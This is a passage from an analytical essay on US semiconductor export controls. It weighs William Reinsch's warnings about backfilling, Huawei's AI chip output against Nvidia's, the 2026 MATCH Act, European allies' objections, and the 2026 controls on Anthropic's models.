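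China's plans for self-reliance were older than the rule. A 2015 government roadmap set a target of making 30 percent of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips at home by 2025. In 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology, although no significant US controls applied to the company at the time. CSIS attributes this effort to fear of future controls, so American policy was affecting Chinese plans well before October 2022.

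Estimates of Chinese makers' share of the chip tools in China after the controls differ widely. Reinsch and colleagues reported a rise from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. The other CSIS study put the share at 9.6 percent of spending in 2023 and cited an outside estimate of 15 percent. Part of the gap may come from counting tools in one case and dollars in the other. Chinese firms mostly sell equipment for older chips, and a lithography machine can cost more than $150 million.

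Evidence on single products is easier to interpret. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had 24 percent of the Chinese market for one type of etching machine in October 2022 and expected to reach 60 percent, while Lam Research's sales in China dropped sharply. But research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had been growing very fast since 2015, and grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. The 2022 rule also stopped Chinese toolmakers from buying American parts and expertise.

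Reinsch's "yes, certainly" is therefore too confident. The rule gave Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy Chinese tools, and some did. But it also made it harder for Chinese firms to build good tools, and the research figures show no clear acceleration.

### Designing out and designing around

The equipment report belongs to a CSIS series on this question that Reinsch co-wrote. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch published the first report in October 2024, also with funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation. It covers advanced packaging, the techniques for joining several chips into one unit. A firm that cannot make the best chips can connect several weaker ones to get similar performance, so packaging gives China a way to design around the controls.

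Its examples are real but offer little evidence about the October 2022 rule. Huawei began exploring stacked chips in 2022. YMTC used advanced packaging in a leading memory chip the same year, but work on that chip must have started before the rule. Huawei had been under US sanctions since 2019, which makes it a better example of a firm designing around controls in general. A more direct response came in March 2024, when Huawei and a partner patented a way to make 5-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by repeating the patterning steps. Analysts doubted that the method could go much beyond 5 nanometres.

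The concern with chip tools is that foreign firms will design out American parts to avoid US controls. An industry source told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising its products as free of US controls. The source believed the practice was widespread. Japanese exports of chip tools to China rose 82 percent in a year, to $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, but Chinese demand was also soaring, so the increase does not prove that Japanese firms displaced American ones. In a 2023 article for the Hinrich Foundation, Reinsch and Emily Benson warned of a repeat of the satellite case. They wrote that the American share in that case fell from 75 to 25 percent, a much steeper drop than official figures show.

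The series found the least cause for concern in design software, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip before a factory makes it. Three companies based in the United States, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the market. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) reports that their share in China fell from 90 percent in 2021 to about 80 percent in 2023. Chinese suppliers had 12.5 percent of the country's market in 2022, but most of their recent growth came between 2018 and 2020, before the October 2022 controls.

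Replacing the American software is hard because designing a chip takes more than 40 steps and few companies offer tools for all of them. The software must also keep up with the chip factories, which update their specifications about once a month. Chinese firms spend around $270 million a year on research, compared with $4.6 billion for the industry worldwide. Experts thought China would need at least another decade to produce leading tools.

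Reinsch and Junusova concluded that in chip design, labour shortages and weak enforcement threatened the United States more than designing out did. They list Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and SEMI ESDA, a trade group for the design-software industry, as the report's funders. The finding is easier to believe because stronger evidence of designing out would have suited these funders better.

Reinsch's caution about new foreign competitors has held up. The foreign firms that the equipment report expects to gain are mostly established ones, such as Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM, while the newcomers are Chinese.

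### How much can Huawei make?

If the rule had only shifted Nvidia's Chinese sales to a rival, that rival would be Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. On paper, its output would have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimate's range.

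Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source, because memory limits Huawei's production. About a third of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, used public production estimates instead and got between 1 and 5 percent for 2025 to 2027, even after doubling his main assumption about Huawei's output.

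Satellite images suggest the same conclusion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it probably held. They estimated its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Their range was 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

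In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Huawei's output is only part of China's computing power. Chinese companies have also bought the weaker chips that Nvidia made for them, smuggled better ones and rented American chips through cloud services. They have also learned to do more with less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that scarcity encouraged more efficient designs, and notes that strong Chinese models now run on Huawei and Cambricon chips. Still, no supplier has come close to replacing what Nvidia could have sold in China.

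### Where the United States could act alone

The backfilling that Reinsch saw in the 1990s has barely happened with AI chips. The United States acted first and without partners, and four years later China still cannot get comparable chips in comparable numbers from anyone else. This counts against any general claim that unilateral controls are futile. It fits Reinsch's choke-point test better, since Nvidia had few rivals, and in 2000 he had allowed for rare exceptions.

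Even here, the United States needed a foreign company to comply. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so American law had to apply to its factories to stop Chinese designers from using them. According to McGuire, TSMC still broke the rules in 2023 and 2024 by making nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei.

By contrast, Chinese plants could buy chip tools for etching, deposition and testing from Japanese, Dutch, German, South Korean or Israeli suppliers, and American toolmakers say they did. The New York Fed's finding that foreign suppliers gained when American ones lost customers also fits Reinsch's account, though neither source shows how large the shift was.

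Much of Huawei's weakness is also due to the allies. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot match TSMC without extreme ultraviolet machines. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has withheld them since 2019. Much of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's recent chips came from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States could stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but it could not have kept Huawei so far behind if ASML had been free to sell its best machines to SMIC.

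It is still unclear whether Reinsch's long-run worry is justified. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to be around four years behind until 2030, partly because they doubt that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Both may be right, and a delay of several years could matter a great deal if AI keeps advancing quickly. But Chinese memory makers are already catching up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.

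## The 2026 disputes over forcing allies to match US rules and over controls on AI models

Reinsch argues that most technology controls need the cooperation of other producers, but he has said less about what Washington should do when those producers would rather keep selling. Washington relied on private talks before Japan and the Netherlands adopted their 2023 controls, and in 2024 it offered easier licensing to countries that matched its rules. Gaps remained in the controls on chipmaking tools. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a deadline after which US law would apply to allied companies whether or not their governments agreed.

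### What the MATCH Act would ban

The bill is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, numbered H.R. 8170 in the U.S. House and S. 4281 in the Senate. As introduced, the House bill would ban the sale of certain tools to anyone in China and impose a much wider ban on supplying particular Chinese companies' plants. It also lists Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea as target countries.

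The countrywide ban would cover tools that no target country makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the list, but the bill requires it to include every immersion lithography machine, the type one step below the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch government already withholds. The list must also include tools for cryogenic etching, for depositing cobalt and for making the vertical connections in stacked chips. Existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt.

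The ban on supplying plants applies to any Chinese facility that makes advanced chips. It also applies to any plant that Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, and to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, three chipmakers named in an earlier defence act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* likewise lists five chip firms restricted by statute. The definition also includes companies that have a joint research agreement with any of these firms, and it doesn't require their plants to be in China.

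For these plants, the ban covers far more than chip tools. It applies to a foreign product if the product was made using American technology, has any American content, or contains a chip that was presumably made with American tools. A Dutch machine built entirely from European parts could therefore fall under US law because one control chip was presumably made with American tools. The ban also covers servicing, including repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

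### The 150 days

| Time after enactment | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| At once | US officials start talks with allied countries that make the tools |
| 60 days | They list the tools and plants |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks |
| 150 days | They certify that every allied supplier has matched the controls, or name those that have not |
| 240 days at most | The deadline if officials use a single 90-day waiver |
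| 5 years | The act expires |

If any ally fell short, US officials would have to extend American controls to exports from that country. They could do this with the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the use of American parts in machines bound for China. They could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its controls.

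The deadline is short compared with the eleven months the EU took to adopt Wassenaar's 2024 decisions, although national governments can act faster. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies can generally impose some controls on chips and tools outside the multilateral regimes, but often have no equivalent of the Entity List. They may therefore find it harder to match a ban aimed at named companies' plants than a ban on a type of machine, but the bill accepts other measures with the same practical effect.

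### The bill's route through Congress

Congress took up the issue while the executive branch was doing little. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, BIS had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee then advanced its own versions of the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. In the Senate, supporters attached all three to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) shows that they planned this by mid-July. Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) reported in late August that conservative groups were pressing House leaders to pass the measures too.

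Until November, the act looked unlikely to become law, according to Reiners's *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026). New reports of Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore then weakened the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued for looser controls. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills.

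As of December 4, the act was not yet law, and negotiators were expected to release the defence bill within days. The bill's text will show how much of the original deadline, waiver and definition of a covered plant remains.

### The sponsors' case

Pete Ricketts, the Republican who leads the Senate bill with the Democrat Andy Kim, said in a statement from Kim's office that US restrictions on chip tools were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". He also complained that Beijing uses front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Ricketts' office, describes the aim as stopping adversaries from buying tools they cannot build themselves. The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, argued similarly in his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking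 Equipment* that allies had not fully matched US controls and that China was exploiting the gaps.

This is largely Reinsch's own complaint about backfilling. But American toolmakers would not get their Chinese customers back, because nobody would be allowed to sell to them. Their gain would be that Japanese and Dutch rivals no longer earn the money the Americans had to give up.

Supporters also offer an explanation for why persuasion has failed. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argues that even allies who share the American worry do not want to be the first to leave the Chinese market. Suppose two allied countries each sell China $5 billion of similar tools a year. If one stops alone, it loses the $5 billion and the other might pick up $3 billion of it. With the MATCH Act's deadline, a country that holds out soon loses its sales too, so it gains little by waiting. *The MATCH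 Act Is the Missing Piece*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that allies will take the threat seriously because the statute requires Washington to carry it out.

This argument is weak because it rests on the assumption that the allies want the ban and only fear going first. If both governments think the ban is not worth $10 billion a year, the deadline takes away their choice without changing their minds. The threat may also be less automatic than it looks. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the act, and President Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping.

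### What the allies object to

European governments seem to disagree with the policy itself. Reiners writes that they have become much tougher on Chinese trade but do not share Washington's interest in holding back China's AI sector. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls worked and nothing was leaking, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

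The Dutch have the most to lose. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and Reiners says the act would in effect stop the company from selling new machines there or honouring its service contracts. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". He then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

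Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Reinsch's argument about research money would support them, because American chipmakers depend on ASML's next machines, and ASML pays for those partly from sales to China. The harm would be smaller if customers elsewhere bought the machines that Chinese plants could no longer order.

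Retaliation is a more immediate risk. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too, and Reiners thinks Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands as a warning to others. In April 2026, China issued regulations that allow countermeasures against what it considers unlawful foreign jurisdiction. An allied toolmaker could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese plant and Chinese penalties for refusing.

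The bill could also give foreign toolmakers a stronger motive to design out American technology. Removing a few US parts would not free a tool from the controls, because the bill covers any tool that has American content or contains a chip made with American tools. That makes the controls very hard to escape in the short run, but over a decade it gives companies and governments a reason to replace the whole supply chain, including the tools that make the control chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also says the bill's breadth and its handling of diplomacy raise serious questions for European allies.

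### What Reinsch's argument implies

In April 2026, Reinsch and his podcast co-host discussed the bill with Kate Koren, a colleague at CSIS, in *Talking Export Control Alignment, New 232s, and Trump's Budget Request*. The following is an inference from his earlier work, not his stated view of the bill.

Reinsch would probably approve of the MATCH Act's focus on chipmaking tools, which were his own example for a mini-regime, and he defended re-export controls in 1997. Forcing allies to match US rules is harder to reconcile with his warning to senators in 2000 that the allies would never again accept a veto like CoCom's. The Act goes further than CoCom did, because only Washington would have a veto.

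The act deals with only one of his three worries, backfilling. It would do nothing about American firms' lost revenue, and it would give China a stronger motive to build its own tools.

### Asking allies to match a moving policy

In January 2026 the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though Washington still approves them case by case. The H200 is a generation behind the Blackwell chips but far better than the A100, which set the limit in 2022. Selling China the older chip and keeping the newest is close to the policy Reinsch ran in the 1990s. For the Dutch, though, it means Washington wants ASML to give up sales to slow Chinese AI while Nvidia earns money from supplying it.

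The United States has a reasonable case for treating chips and lithography machines differently, because a chip does a fixed amount of computing, while a lithography machine can print chips for many years. But the case holds only if the United States applies the distinction consistently, and its policy has changed direction more than once. Congress is trying to limit the president's ability to make further deals. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills moving through Congress with the MATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

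On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", that is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using restricted chips in data centres outside China. The rule makes American policy more consistent, because a ban on shipping a chip achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chip in another country. It also puts new limits on whom foreign data centres may serve. An ally deciding whether to give up Chinese sales for good has seen Washington loosen one control and tighten another within eleven months.

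### Reinsch on the controls on Anthropic's models

In 2026 the administration also imposed export controls on the most advanced AI models of Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. Reinsch responded in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column written after his retirement. He used the case to discuss what goes wrong with export controls in general, and left the terms of these controls and the origins of the dispute to others. The dispute was still open when he wrote, and he thought Anthropic would most likely add enough testing and defences against cyberattack to satisfy the government.

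Reinsch argued that controlling too little lets adversaries obtain military capabilities, while controlling too much costs American firms revenue and pushes buyers toward other suppliers, whose products may be worse but are "better than nothing". He thought the Anthropic case mainly illustrated the second danger, and cited satellites, high-performance computers and chipmaking tools among the precedents. The computer and satellite cases support his argument less well than he implied.

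AI models may fit his argument better than those examples. Reiners notes that Europe already benefits from Chinese competition with the closed American labs, so a foreign customer who loses access to an American model has an alternative. Whether it is comparable depends on the use. A slightly weaker model may be fine for office work, but an intelligence agency could care a great deal about a small difference in the ability to find software flaws.

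Reinsch also criticized people who want to export as much as possible and make American technology the world standard. He wrote that exports on that scale will reach China and Russia, because sellers and officials fail to check customers or because criminals divert the goods. Such leaks mattered less when the United States had no close competitor. He also rejected the belief that companies can solve the problem with technical safeguards, since no fix is permanent. He compared the competition to a marathon, which a runner can win only by tripping the other runner or by running faster, and he favored running faster.

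That conclusion is weak. Reinsch wrote in the same column that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, and faster American progress doesn't reduce that danger. It may increase it by giving anyone who steals or diverts models access to stronger ones. Safeguards may also be useful even though none is permanent, because one may only need to hold until the next model comes out.

Reinsch is also less hopeful in the column than he was in 2022 and 2023, when he thought small groups of producers could succeed where Wassenaar had failed. He did not propose such a group for AI models, likely in part because China is a leading producer. Even if friendly countries agreed to withhold their models, China, the country they were worried about, would still be the main alternative supplier.

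### Is a few years' delay enough?

The strongest reply to Reinsch is that if the contest over AI is decided within a few years, a control that delays China for that long may be worth having. This could hold even if he is right about much of the long run, and the control later drives customers away from American firms and helps China build its own industry. Reinsch himself expected the 2022 chip rule to work in the short run, and Huawei's lag behind Nvidia suggests that a delay of several years is possible.

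The strength of the reply depends on how likely the decisive moment is to come during the delay, and how much the delay would raise America's chance of being ahead at that moment. Suppose being ahead then is worth 100 units, the control does 20 units of long-run damage, and the delay would raise America's chance of being ahead by 30 percentage points. If there is an 80 percent chance that the moment comes during the delay, the expected gain is 24 units and the control is worthwhile. If the chance is only 50 percent, the expected gain is 15 units, which is less than the damage.

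People on Reinsch's side can doubt both numbers. The competition may be long and have no decisive moment, with the follower continually copying the leader. China can also respond to scarce chips by making more efficient models, so its models may lag less than its hardware. Some of the harm would also come early. China's rare-earth restrictions hurt companies within the same year, and a quarrel with the Netherlands could damage cooperation on keeping extreme ultraviolet machines from China, the restriction that does the most to hold it back.

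Their opponents can answer that waiting also does harm, and that American firms can rebuild a lost market more easily than the country can recover a lost lead in a technology with military uses. But if they are right that time is short, they have more reason to restrict chips and remote access than new tools. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December 2026, its deadline for allies would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the waiver. Chinese plants would keep the machines they already had. The ban on servicing could reduce their output fairly soon, but a ban on new machines would mostly affect chips planned for later years.
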